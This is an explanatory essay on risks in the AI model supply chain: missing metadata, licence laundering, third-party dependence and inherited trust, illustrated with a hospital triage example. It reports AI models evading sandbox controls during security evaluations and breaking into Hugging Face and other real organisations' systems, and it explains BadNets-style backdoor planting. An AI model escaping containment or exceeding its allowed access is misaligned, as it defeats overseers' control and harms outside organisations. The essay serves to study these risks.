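# Missing metadata, third-party dependence and inherited trust as structural causes of risk in AI development

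## How AI models are assembled from parts made by others

Most developers of AI systems build their product on a model that another organisation trained, or on a version that someone else has already modified, and add data and code from other outside sources. Engineers call this chain of suppliers the AI supply chain, by analogy with manufacturing. Parts and people closer to the origin are upstream, and those who build on them are downstream. Building on existing models spares hospitals and small companies training costs they could not afford, but it also leaves many of them running systems whose parts they cannot fully account for.

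### Weights and the ways to change them

A neural network is a fixed calculation with a great many adjustable numbers in it, the weights. In the basic design each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced and works out a new list:

aᵢ = φ(wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the output of layer i, wᵢ is a table of weights, bᵢ is a list of further adjustable numbers (the biases, which people usually count among the weights) and φ is a simple non-linear function. Engineers choose the architecture, which consists of the number of layers, their sizes and φ, but a training program finds the weights. It runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

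Pre-training is the first and most expensive round of training, on a broad mass of text, images or sound. It produces a base model, which others then adapt. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller and more specific set of examples, such as medical notes, which changes the pre-trained weights. An adapter has a similar effect at lower cost. Its author leaves the base model's weights unchanged, trains a small set of extra weights and distributes only those, for others to attach. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, in the simplest case by averaging them. Quantisation, a common form of compression, stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model takes up less memory but loses some precision. Distillation trains a new model (the "student") on the outputs of an existing one (the "teacher"), and the student may never receive any of the teacher's weights. Each of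 these operations on an existing model produces a derived model.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, drew family trees for the models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. One tree starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 146 descendants. Thirteen quantised copies and five fine-tuned versions derive directly from IBM's model. Only two of these eighteen have descendants of their own, yet the tree runs to five generations. Some other chains on the site are nearly forty generations deep. A developer who uses a model at the end of such a chain is building on the work of dozens of people, most of whom have never been in contact with each other.

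### What a model hub holds

Hugging Face is a model hub, a public site where people upload, describe and download models and datasets. Each model has its own repository, a versioned folder with a web page. The folder holds the model's weights, a configuration file that specifies its architecture and, for language models, the files for the tokeniser, which splits text into units the network can process. The repository also has metadata, which is information about the model such as its task, language, licence, training datasets and the base model it came from. A model card describes the model's purpose, training, evaluation and limits. Uploaders can leave much of the metadata and model card blank.

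A programmer can load a model with very little code. In an example from *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a programmer imports a loading library, then writes one line to fetch a tokeniser and another to fetch a multilingual language model, which is identified only by a short name. Yasmin and colleagues also examined 401 open-source projects that rely on pre-trained models for their core function and found that 52.6% used more than one.

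Hugging Face has grown very fast. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) counted 2,942,466 public models on it in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*. (An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, data, code and licences in a system; most of those that Erfan and colleagues generated were far from complete.) Of the public models, 100,576 have creation dates in 2022, 1,145,805 in 2025, and 632,358 in the part of 2026 that the snapshot covers. Hugging Face began to log creation dates only on 2 March 2022 and, as Laufer and colleagues point out, gave every older model that date. The 2022 count therefore probably includes models from earlier years, and yearly uploads have, if anything, grown by more than the elevenfold rise in the raw numbers.

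The figure of nearly three million uploads, however, overstates how many parts are in serious use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses the hub's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025, excluding repeat downloads by the same user on the same day. More than half of the 1.88 million models then on the site had fewer than 200 downloads each, and together these models accounted for only 2.4% of all downloads. Even so, developers have far more parts to choose from than anyone could examine by hand.

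### From shared datasets to hubs

Researchers shared datasets long before they widely shared models. Different laboratories trained and tested their models on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with a yearly contest. After a neural network won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin in 2012, researchers began to share the networks too. By 2017 anyone could download well-known image networks such as AlexNet, VGG and Inception, retrain the last few layers for a new task and get excellent results after a few hours on a single graphics processor. Training from scratch could take weeks on many processors, so those who still wanted to do it often rented the machines or handed the job to a cloud company.

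*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) examines what a dishonest supplier could do to a customer who either outsources training or downloads a finished network. It assumes that the customer tests the network on examples the supplier has never seen and accepts it only if the accuracy is high enough. The supplier can pass this test by planting a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Without the trigger the network performs well, so the customer's test does not reveal the backdoor.

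Gu and colleagues showed that a backdoor can survive when a customer retrains a model for a new task. They trained a detector of American traffic signs on data that included pictures of stop signs bearing a small sticker and labeled "speed limit". The detector was 89.3% accurate on ordinary images, compared with 90.0% for one trained on clean data, but it classified stop signs with a yellow square sticker as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time. They then retrained the network on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting customer might. Its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the sticker, while the sticker barely affected a network retrained from a clean detector. The effect was weaker than in the original attack, and the experiment tested only one kind of network and one pair of tasks.

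In the last part of their paper, which has held up best, Gu and colleagues examined the "model supply chain", their phrase for the process by which people find, download and retrain models. They inspected the Caffe Model Zoo, the most popular source of models at the time, which listed 39 models on a wiki page that an attacker could have edited. Many entries gave a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which lets a downloader confirm that the file has not changed, but 22 linked entries had none. For one popular model, the published hash did not match the file. None of the 24 comments under it mentioned the mismatch, so apparently nobody was checking. Gu and colleagues suspected a forgetful author rather than an attack, but a real substitution would have looked the same.

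Hugging Face's hub began in 2019 as a way to distribute versions of two early language models, BERT and GPT-2. Longpre and colleagues found that companies accounted for 69.2% of downloads among the most popular models up to 2022. Thousands of hobbyists then made adapters for Stable Diffusion, an image generator with openly released weights, so that it could produce particular artistic styles. By 2025 the companies' share had fallen to 37.0%, and individual users had passed them with 38.7%. By then, groups such as lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community were also converting and compressing other people's base models rather than training their own. These three accounted for over 22% of downloads of new models in the year to August 2025. A large share of users therefore run a file that did not come from the organisation they associate with the model.

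### Why a model is not just another software library

Programmers have relied on other people's code for decades, which raises the question of whether models add anything new. Software libraries have their own supply chain failures, but a library does what its source code specifies. People wrote that code, and others can read it and compare each new version with the old one line by line. Projects usually list the libraries they need in a single file, which a package manager can process automatically.

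Yasmin and colleagues define the newer kind of dependency as one whose behaviour comes from learned parameters rather than explicit source code. A clean traffic-sign detector and a backdoored one can share the same architecture and run the same arithmetic in the same order, differing only in the values of w and b in the layer equation above. A person who opens either file finds millions of uncommented numbers, and reading them does not show what the model will do. Testing shows what it does only on the inputs that somebody thought to try, and BadNets exploited that gap. Updates have the same problem, since retraining can change behaviours that the person doing it did not mean to change.

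A reviewer with enough time can work through a software library's source code but has no comparable procedure for a large model. The difference is still one of degree, since hardly anyone reads all the code of the libraries they install, and researchers have some ways to study a network's internals.

Model files can also contain ordinary code, and older methods do help with this. Some formats allow a file to run commands on the computer that loads it, and scanners look for them. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traces one such case, a small model that sorts text by sentiment. The model had over 655,000 downloads, even though a public security database had flagged its file format as a route for running arbitrary code. Nguyen and colleagues found 594 references to it in 449 code repositories, 24 models that others had fine-tuned from it and 82 hosted applications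 that used it. A scanner can catch a dangerous file format, but it doesn't test whether the sentiment scores are accurate or whether they flip when a certain word appears.

### A hospital's triage assistant

In an invented example, the emergency department of a mid-sized hospital wants an assistant that reads the nurse's note on each arriving patient and suggests how urgently that patient needs a doctor. The hospital has a technical team of three and no budget to train a model. The team finds a compressed model on a hub that seems to do the job, loads it with a free library and runs it on the hospital's own computers. That one file is the work of a chain of suppliers. A start-up fine-tuned a large company's base model on medical text. An anonymous user then made an adapter for the start-up's version, training it on practice notes written by another model. Finally, a volunteer group merged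 the adapter into the model and compressed the result.

| Outside part | Supplier | What the hospital knows | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Large AI company | Company, version, licence, published test scores | What the training data contained |
| Fine-tuned version | Medical software start-up | Start-up's name, its stated base model, a one-page model card | Which medical texts the start-up used |
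| Adapter for a five-level urgency scale | Anonymous account on the hub | Account name, download count, name of the dataset | Who the author is, and how the author tested it |
| Compressed file, the one the hospital runs | Volunteer group that repackages models | Group's name, file size, bits per weight | Whether the file really comes from the start-up's model and the adapter, and from which versions |
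| Dataset of practice patient notes | Another account on the hub | That a language model wrote the notes | Which model, and with what instructions |
| Loading library | Open-source project | Exact version, full source code, public list of known flaws | How carefully the maintainers vet changes |
| Evaluation | Outside testing firm | An accuracy figure and the name of the model | Which file the firm tested |

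Before switching the assistant on, the team tests it on 500 old cases and finds that it mostly agrees with the hospital's senior nurses. This is a sensible precaution, but the customer in BadNets ran the same check. The library is the only one of the seven parts whose workings the team could read if it had the time.

Three features of this arrangement affect its risk. Missing metadata is a lack of reliable records about a part, as when the hospital cannot find out which model wrote the practice notes. Third-party dependence means needing a part or service that an outside party controls, so a flaw in the library, or a licence change by the base model's owner, becomes the hospital's problem. Inherited trust is reliance on a part because of its apparent source, ancestor, host or popularity, without checking the part itself. This is roughly how a file came to be trusted because of a well-known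 company's name, though the company never touched it.

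## Missing metadata: which records of origin are absent, and why

Other people know, or once knew, most of what the hospital does not know about its triage assistant. The anonymous user who made the adapter knows how they tested it, and whoever generated the practice notes knows which language model wrote them. The hospital lacks this knowledge because these people did not write the information down, wrote it where the hospital would not look, or gave the hospital no way to check it.

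### Metadata, documentation, provenance and attestation

On a hub, much of a part's metadata sits in fixed fields that a program can read. Documentation includes this metadata as well as prose for human readers. For example, a model card might warn that a triage model does badly on notes about small children, and no standard field covers that warning.

Provenance is the whole history of a part: who made it, what they made it from, how they made it, and who has held it since. Every model has a provenance, even if nobody has recorded any of it. Lineage is the portion of provenance that links a model to its ancestors. The ancestors of the hospital's file are the base model, the start-up's version and the adapter. The practice notes are data, so they are part of the file's provenance but not its lineage. However, the unnamed model that wrote them is arguably an ancestor, because the adapter learned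 from its outputs.

An attestation is a signed statement about a part. The signer uses a cryptographic key to tie the statement to the hash of a specific file, so anyone can confirm who made the statement and which file it describes. The base-model field on a hub page is not an attestation, because the uploader types it in without signing it. A dishonest start-up could still sign a false list of its training texts, but it would find the list hard to disown later, and nobody else could pass the list off as a description of a different file.

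### Absent, scattered, false and unverifiable records

A record of origin can fail in four ways, and the triage assistant's records could fail in all four. The record of which model generated the practice notes is absent, and if the author has deleted the script that produced the notes, nobody will be able to recover it.

The record of the start-up's medical texts could instead be scattered. Suppose the start-up did list the texts, but in the appendix to a conference paper that its model card does not link to. A team of three that looks only on the hub will conclude that no record exists.

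If the volunteer group's page lists version 2 of the start-up's model as the source of the compressed file, but the volunteer on duty compressed version 1, which the start-up withdrew because it underrated chest pain, the record is false. If the volunteer did use version 2, the record is true, but the hospital cannot verify it because the group published nothing that would let the hospital compare its file with the start-up's.

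An accurate record and a false one look the same to the hospital, so it has to treat both with equal suspicion, and a supplier who takes the trouble to be accurate gets little credit. Filling in more fields would help with absent records, and better links would help with scattered ones, but neither would help here. The hospital needs evidence it can check, which attestation is meant to provide.

Large surveys of hubs mostly count absent records, because a program can easily detect an empty field. They tend to count scattered records as absent and false ones as present, so their totals can be too high or too low.

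### What a completeness score of 54 means

Erfan and colleagues took the 97,940 models on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads, about 3% of the hub, and ran each through a free tool from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. The tool gathers what it can find about a model, arranges it as a bill of materials and gives the result a score out of 100. It sorts the fields into five categories, each with a weight Wᵢ, and calculates:

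Sᵢ = (fields present in category i ÷ all fields in category i) × Wᵢ

Final score = (S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₄ + S₅) × P

P is a penalty factor. The tool takes off 10% if two or three "critical" fields are missing, 20% if four or more are, and a further 5% if at least five "important" fields are missing. The mean results by category were as follows.

| Category | Weight | Mean share of fields present | Mean points |
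|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata (here only the model's purpose, supplier and similar facts) | 20 | 40% | 8.00 |
| Basic information about the component | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |

The points total 57.0 before penalties. A 5% penalty would reduce that to 54.15, close to the reported mean of 54.31, so nearly every model seems to have received only the 5% penalty.

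A record that scores 54 is far less than half complete. The four required fields describe the bill of materials itself: its format, the version of that format, a serial number and a version number. The tool can supply all four for any model, so every bill starts with 20 points. It can also take the model's name from the repository, and the website and download location it lists lead back to the hub. It found a description for 99.99% of the models, but only 211 of these descriptions contained anything beyond placeholder text.

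Fields like these account for much of even the lowest scores. Every model had at least 40% of the metadata fields, 71.5% of the basic ones, 6% of the model-card fields and 50% of the external references. A model at the minimum in every category gets 20 + 8 + 14.3 + 1.8 + 5 = 49.1 points, or 46.6 after the 5% penalty, which is the lowest score in the study. The average is less than eight points higher. The best score was 68.7, which 269 models reached, many of them compressed copies of well-known models such as Llama and Gemma. The hospital's compressed file could be among them even if its page named the wrong version, because a model's score doesn't depend on whether its entries are true.

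The bills name training datasets for 38,542 models (39.35%) and training settings for 25.40%. They list technical limitations for 16.74% and an assessment of safety risks for 9.76%. Seven other model-card fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, are empty for every model. It is unlikely that nobody behind nearly 98,000 models ever stated what a model was for. The tool probably misses such statements in the free text of model cards, so the empty fields reflect its limits at least as much as omissions by uploaders. Erfan and colleagues accept that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear.

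Records also tend to go missing together, so a user who finds one gap often cannot fill it from other records. Technical limitations are listed for 49.04% of models that cite a paper and name a dataset, but for only 2.87% of the 18,667 models with no licence, dataset or paper.

### How many models name their origins

A score over 97,940 fairly popular models leaves out most of the models on Hugging Face. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) began with all 1,922,385 models on the site on 8 August 2025. Only 29.6% had a base model listed, and 7.1% had a training dataset listed. The base-model field can rightly be blank, because a model trained from scratch has no base model. A missing training dataset is harder to excuse, though someone who merely compresses a model could reasonably rely on the original model's page to list it.

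The 39.35% that Erfan and colleagues found is much higher than 7.1%, most likely because people who publish widely used models document them better. Even among popular models, however, disclosure has declined. Longpre and colleagues studied the 200 most downloaded models of each week from June 2020 to August 2025, a total of 2,875 models that accounted for about half of all downloads. Trained annotators looked up what the developers had disclosed. Up to 2022, models whose training data was both disclosed and available made up 79.3% of these downloads. Their share fell to 58.5% in 2023, 53.5% in 2024 and about 39% in 2025. Over the same period, the share for models with undisclosed data rose from 9.8% to 43.1%.

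| What the study counted | Share with training data on record |
|---|---|
| All 1,922,385 models, August 2025 (Jewitt and colleagues) | 7.1% |
| 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, 2026 (Erfan and colleagues) | 39.35% |
| Downloads of the most popular models, up to 2022 (Longpre and colleagues) | 79.3% |
| Downloads of the most popular models, 2025 (Longpre and colleagues) | 39.8% |

The two figures near 39% are similar by coincidence, since one is a share of models and the other a share of downloads. The fall since 2022 happened at least partly because users moved from small models that classify or index text to newer models that generate it, which more often come without a list of their training data. It does not mean that developers went back and deleted information. A hospital that chooses a newer model from the hub is therefore more likely to get one without that list.

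### Licence labels without the licence

Licences are easier to audit than most metadata, because their terms specify what must accompany the work. Jewitt and colleagues focused on three permissive licences, MIT, Apache-2.0 and BSD-3-Clause. These let anyone use, change and redistribute a work, provided they pass on the licence text and the owner's copyright notice.

The audit traced datasets on Hugging Face through the models trained on them to applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share source code. To check that an application used a model and did not merely mention its name, Jewitt and colleagues parsed its code for commands that load models. They then kept the chains in which the dataset, the model and the application all had one of the three permissive labels.

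Of the 4,077 models in these chains, 95.8% lacked the licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the 16,408 applications, 74.2% had both. Money and legal staff do not seem to improve compliance. Jewitt and colleagues also checked 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most followed verified organisations on the hub, and seven of the 462 complied.

The design of the two sites may account for much of this difference. A GitHub project is a tree of files, and programmers usually put one called LICENSE at the top. On Hugging Face, an uploader names a licence in the header of the model card, and the page displays that name whether or not the licence text is included. Jewitt and colleagues suggest this explanation, which fits their figures, but they did not test it.

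Even complete records are rarely passed on. The audit found 2,104 links to applications from the few models that had both the license text and the copyright notice, and the application kept the model's notice in 121 of them (5.75%). For links from fully documented datasets to models, the figure was 16 out of 58 (27.59%), which is too few cases to be reliable. The check looked for the literal wording of the notice, so credit given in different wording was counted as missing. It is also unsettled whether someone who trains a model on a dataset has to pass on the dataset's notice, and Jewitt and colleagues do not claim to decide that.

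They argue that a person who reuses a work without these documents may fall outside the licence, and so have no more right to it than to any other copyrighted material. This is the worst case, since an owner who chose "MIT" from a menu would probably have trouble suing people who relied on that label, and the text of the MIT licence is easy to find. The missing copyright notice is a harder problem, because nobody can pass on the name of an owner whom no file identifies. The label is also useful only if the person who chose it had the right to license the work.

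### Labels that change on the way downstream

That last condition often fails. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application and compared the licences along each chain. They call it "licence laundering" when a part loses its licence terms downstream or acquires terms that nobody upstream had granted.

In 62.3% of the chains, at least one part had no declared licence. By default, the creator of such a part keeps all rights to it. Yet 88.8% of the chains that began with an unlicensed dataset led to a model with a definite licence. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small language model that 1,656 of the applications used, is labelled Apache-2.0. The label doesn't show that nine of the model's 21 declared training datasets have no licence, or that another three have share-alike licences, which require anyone who makes a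 derivative to release it on the same terms.

A tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases in which an unlicensed dataset leads to a licensed model. ImageNet-1K, a version of the photograph collection from the early image contests, was used for 243 models, 208 of which have a definite licence. The people who released a few such datasets could resolve many of these cases by stating their terms, if they hold the rights. However, Jewitt and colleagues counted vague entries such as "other" as no licence, so some of these datasets may have terms that a human reader could find.

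The same study examined the 87,639 chains in which every part had a declared licence. Permissive terms survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, while each category of licence with stronger obligations survived in less than 7%. This contrast is less damning than it looks, because many developers give their own code a permissive licence out of habit. A developer who would have chosen MIT anyway counts as having preserved one dataset's permissive terms and dropped another's share-alike terms, though they may have read neither. A different licence on the application also doesn't prove a breach, since a program that only loads a model can have its own licence for its own code.

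The figures do show that a downstream label reveals very little about the upstream terms. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a licence that restricts its use, but of the 321 licensed applications in the study that used StarCoder, 314 had no trace of that licence in their own labels. Some licences of this type rule out medical decision-making. If the licence on the hospital's adapter did so, and the volunteer group then labelled the merged file "Apache-2.0", the hospital would have a false record and no reason to doubt it.

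### Why suppliers leave records out

Counting empty metadata fields does not show why they are empty. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) asked about the reasons in a survey of 50 producers, who had published language models on Hugging Face, and 95 consumers, who had used models from the hub in applications on GitHub.

Only 22.0% of the producers reported complete documentation for more than four-fifths of their models. Judging by the percentages, 39 producers answered a further question about what got in the way. Time pressure was always or often an obstacle for 64.1% of them, and the technical difficulty of capturing every detail was for 38.5%. The lack of a clear standard for what to include was an obstacle for 28.2%, and the same share cited a belief that there was little demand for detailed documentation.

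The consumers' answers suggest that this belief is mistaken. Incomplete or unclear documentation was among the three main worries about reusing a model for 31.6% of them. The only more common worry was performance that did not match the producer's claims. But consumers rarely seem to ask for the missing facts. They search GitHub and research papers, read forums, run small tests of their own or switch to another model. A producer who loses a user this way probably never hears about it. Writing the records takes the producer an afternoon and mostly benefits strangers, so a producer with a deadline has good reason to skip it.

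Producers and consumers also disagree about where information belongs. Ajibode and colleagues asked producers where they would put 20 kinds of information and consumers where they would look for them, and the answers differed significantly for 16. For example, 67.5% of producers describe the training settings in the README, the introductory text file of a repository, while 42.0% of consumers look for them in a configuration file. Some of the disagreement may only be about names. For evaluation results, 65.0% of producers chose the README and 37.7% of consumers chose the model card, but on Hugging Face the two are the same file.

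Scattered records are still an obstacle. When Ajibode and colleagues asked what made a model's lineage hard to trace, 54.0% of producers and 42.1% of consumers cited information spread across several sites, while 40.0% of producers and 45.3% of consumers cited base models that their creators had not documented. Fewer than a third of either group had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. If a flaw turned up in the start-up's model, the hospital would therefore have to do what most of these respondents do and test its own system for the flaw, though the tests might miss it.

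The survey is small, and only 7.17% of the producers and 5.07% of the consumers invited took part. People who spend twenty minutes on a questionnaire about documentation may well care about it more than others do, in which case actual practice is worse than the results indicate. The answers are also self-reported, and people are more comfortable admitting to time pressure than to secrecy.

Only 12.8% of the producers who answered said that competitive concerns always or often held them back, and 10.3% said that details of the base model were proprietary. Competition may matter more than these figures indicate, because nearly two-thirds of the producers publish between one and five models a year, and the survey provides little evidence about the large companies whose base models others build on. Longpre and colleagues, whose data is dominated by the most popular models, suggest that developers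 restrict access more as models become commercially valuable. Haste may explain most of the empty fields on the hub, while commercial secrecy may explain a larger share of the empty fields that affect the most people.

Legal exposure gives developers another reason not to disclose their training data. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT license label although authors and publishers had not licensed the books. Several companies, including Anthropic, trained models on it, and rights holders sued. The court held that training on the books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, a settlement approved in July 2026, as Jewitt and colleagues recount in their laundering study. Developers who have followed this case may reasonably fear that disclosing all their training data would invite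 lawsuits. There is little direct evidence of this motive, however. In the survey, 17.9% of producers cited uncertainty about what they could safely disclose, which covers more than lawsuits.

Lawsuits can also push developers towards better records, because a developer who has permission for everything in the training data is safer with documents to prove it. Developers with doubtful sources have the strongest legal reason to keep quiet, so a blank field for training data is a small warning, and Jewitt and colleagues advise users to treat it as one. The warning is only a small one because many producers leave the field blank for lack of time.

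### Composer 2 and its unnamed base model

In March 2026, Cursor, which makes AI coding software, released a prominent coding model called Composer 2 and published its test results. Cursor did not mention in the announcement that it had used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the base model.

According to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*, within hours a developer inspecting responses from Cursor's servers noticed an internal model identifier that began with "kimi-k2p5". Cursor then confirmed the base model. Aman Sanger, a Cursor co-founder, said it was "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and promised to name the base next time. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, added that only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model went into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training.

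The omission does not appear to have hidden a breach of licence. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor was using Kimi K2.5 through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI. Even so, Cursor gave its customers no record that it was using the model.

Sanger says Cursor made a mistake, and the reports do not disprove this. But Cursor had a commercial reason to present Composer 2 as its own work. It sells access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with both, and The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) describes having its own model as a strategic necessity for Cursor.

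The case involves two of the defects in the triage example. The record of the base model was absent until an outsider identified the model from a name Cursor had left in its software. If Cursor had been more careful and changed the name, customers might still not know. Robinson's figure of a quarter may well be accurate, but it is an unverifiable record because nobody outside Cursor can measure how much computing went into each stage.

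Some customers had practical reasons to want the information. An organisation with a rule against Chinese models, for instance, could not have told from the announcement whether the rule applied to Composer 2. The origin of the base model later became an issue for Cursor too. In November, Faisal (2026) reported in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that the company had told two committees of the US House of Representatives it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models.

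Cursor has since become more open about the base model. It described in a paper how it trained Composer 2, starting from Kimi's weights. When it released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reported the same base. However, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a review of Composer 2.5, lists the additional training data as undisclosed.

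## Third-party dependence: relying on suppliers a developer does not control

If every supplier of the hospital's triage assistant published complete and accurate records, the hospital would know who made each of the assistant's seven outside parts. It would still need the library's maintainers to fix security flaws and the start-up to correct medical errors in its model, and the records would not help much if either stopped work.

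### What counts as dependence

Third-party dependence is the need for a part or service that someone else controls. The dependence is stronger when the customer would lose more if the supplier failed or stopped supplying it, and when finding a replacement would take longer.

Dependence differs from reuse, outsourcing and market concentration. A programmer who copies a short, freely licensed script into a program reuses it but needs nothing more from its author. Outsourcing, or paying someone else to do a task, creates little dependence if another firm could quickly take over. Market concentration is the extent to which a few suppliers hold most of a market, whereas dependence concerns one customer's position and can be severe even when there are many suppliers. Many people on the hub compress models, but the hospital runs one group's file. If that file is defective, the hospital must test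 a replacement before switching to it.

A customer also depends less on a supplier if it holds its own copy of the file. The hospital runs its copy on its own computers, so the assistant will keep working if the volunteer group deletes its account. If the hospital instead sent each nurse's note to a model on a company's servers, the assistant would stop when the company closed the service, and could change whenever the company updated the model. Even with its own copy, the hospital still relies on other people for repairs, and the copy retains any faults the file had when it was downloaded.

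Hugging Face ran into this difference in July 2026, while investigating a break-in. Its staff first tried to analyse the attacker's commands with leading models through commercial services, but the models' safety restrictions hindered the analysis. SC Media reported that they finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. The restrictions exist for good reasons, but Hugging Face could not control them in an emergency.

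Dependence can also be indirect. The hospital chose its loading library, but not the smaller libraries that library relies on. A customer can question or drop a direct supplier, but may not know who its supplier's suppliers are. In *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Melina Beykou writes that organisations buying AI products have little or no insight into the underlying datasets, weights and hosting services.

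### Many parts in one product, and one part in many products

Suppose a product has n parts, each with probability p of a serious fault, and the faults are independent. The product is free of faults only if every part is sound, so:

P(at least one fault) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each part has a 1% chance of being faulty (p = 1%), the chance that at least one of the hospital's seven parts is faulty is 6.8%. With 50 parts, it rises to 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%. The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody has good figures for real models and datasets.

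A second calculation compares 100 products that all contain the same part with 100 products that each contain a different one. Every part again has a 1% chance of a fault, and a faulty part makes every product that contains it fail.

| | One shared part | 100 separate parts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that nothing fails | 99% | 36.6% |
| Chance that five or more products fail | 1% | 0.3% |
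| Chance that all 100 fail at once | 1% | 10⁻²⁰⁰, in effect zero |

The average is the same in both columns. Sharing makes failures rarer, but each one affects everybody. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when many systems fail together because they share one faulty part or supplier. Ambulances can take patients to the next hospital if one hospital's triage assistant breaks down, but not if the assistants in 100 neighbouring hospitals break down on the same night.

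The comparison assumes that a part's 1% chance of a fault stays the same when the part is shared, which is doubtful. An attacker who can reach 100 products through one part will try harder to get into it. Beykou compares an attack on a widely used software package to swapping the bolts in a trusted warehouse for defective ones, so that every product built with them is flawed. But a part with 100 users also has more people who might notice a fault.

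### A map of who supplies whom

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) built a network of organisations from public documents to find out how much organisations share suppliers. They started with 36 large model providers and ran Google searches for each one, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026, using words such as "partnership", "investment" and "acquisition". They then used a language model to extract each pair of related organisations from the more than 13,000 resulting pages, along with the kind of relationship and its direction. This produced about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after they dropped those that appeared fewer than three times.

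Google has the most links (1,345), followed by Nvidia (1,163), Microsoft (1,031), OpenAI (981) and Anthropic (771). The order changes when organisations are scored by how far upstream they sit in the supply chain, with the chip manufacturer TSMC first and American government bodies among the lowest.

To measure concentration, Cen and colleagues took each company's share sᵢ of all the relationships between companies and calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index:

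H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The inverse, 1/H, is the number of equally connected companies that would give the same result.

| Part of the network | Companies | Relationships held by the top 10% | 1/H |
|---|---|---|---|
| All established ties | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
| Computing hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38.2 |

Hardware is the most concentrated part. Its 740 companies produce the same index as about 18 companies of equal standing would.

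Cen and colleagues looked for chokepoints by dividing the network into clusters of organisations that mostly deal with one another and counting each organisation's links to other clusters. Google (574), OpenAI (496) and Microsoft (459) have the most. In computing hardware, Nvidia has 165 and AMD, in second place, has 48. Cen and colleagues infer that the network is sensitive to the failure of these organisations. This is plausible for Nvidia, whose chips are hard to replace, but a count of links doesn't measure how quickly customers could switch to another supplier.

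The choice of seeds affects all these results. The 15 organisations with the most links were all among the 36 seeds, and searching for news about a seed such as Snowflake every month for four years will turn up many links to it. Cen and colleagues acknowledge the bias towards large model providers. The prominence of TSMC and AMD is better evidence, since neither was a seed. The sources were also mostly in English, and private deals are missing. About 80% of the relationships appear in only one document in a given month, presumably often a press release. The extraction seems accurate. Of 50 relationships that the team checked by hand, 45 were right in every respect and one had the wrong status. The team could not check the sources for the other four.

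Cen and colleagues also conclude that concentration is rising. The top tenth's share has gone up since the end of 2023, but so has 1/H, and a higher 1/H means less concentration. Both measures would rise if there were more big companies and more small ones, with the big ones gaining share, so the trend is less clear than the conclusion suggests.

A map of publicised deals is also likely to omit small suppliers that many organisations use. Two of the suppliers behind the failures of 2026, a testing firm with about 45 employees and an open-source library, do not appear in its rankings of central organisations. Hugging Face does appear, ranked ninth among organisations that supply others.

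### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face depends on its uploaders, most of whom it does not know. Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, a malicious dataset caused the company's data-processing system to run an attacker's code. The attacker then gained access to some internal datasets and to credentials for Hugging Face's services, according to SC Media. The attacker was a set of AI models. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models, during an internal security evaluation, had got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems.

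The hub's users depended in turn on Hugging Face's defences, and could not have prevented the breach by securing their own computers. If the attacker had altered a popular model, everyone who downloaded it afterwards would have received the altered version. The hospital had an older copy and would have been safe until its next update.

Hugging Face found no evidence that this had happened. It said its published software packages were "verified clean", but said only that it had no evidence of changes to the public models and datasets. Users had to take this largely on trust, since only Hugging Face could examine its internal systems. The breach was a serious failure at one supplier, but no one has shown that it became a common-cause failure among its users.

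### One testing firm, four laboratories

Before releasing a model, AI companies test whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Several hire Irregular, an Israeli start-up, to run these tests in simulated networks. The Indian Express's *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* puts Irregular's staff at roughly 45. In 2026, models from four of Irregular's customers got out of these simulations and broke into the systems of real organisations.

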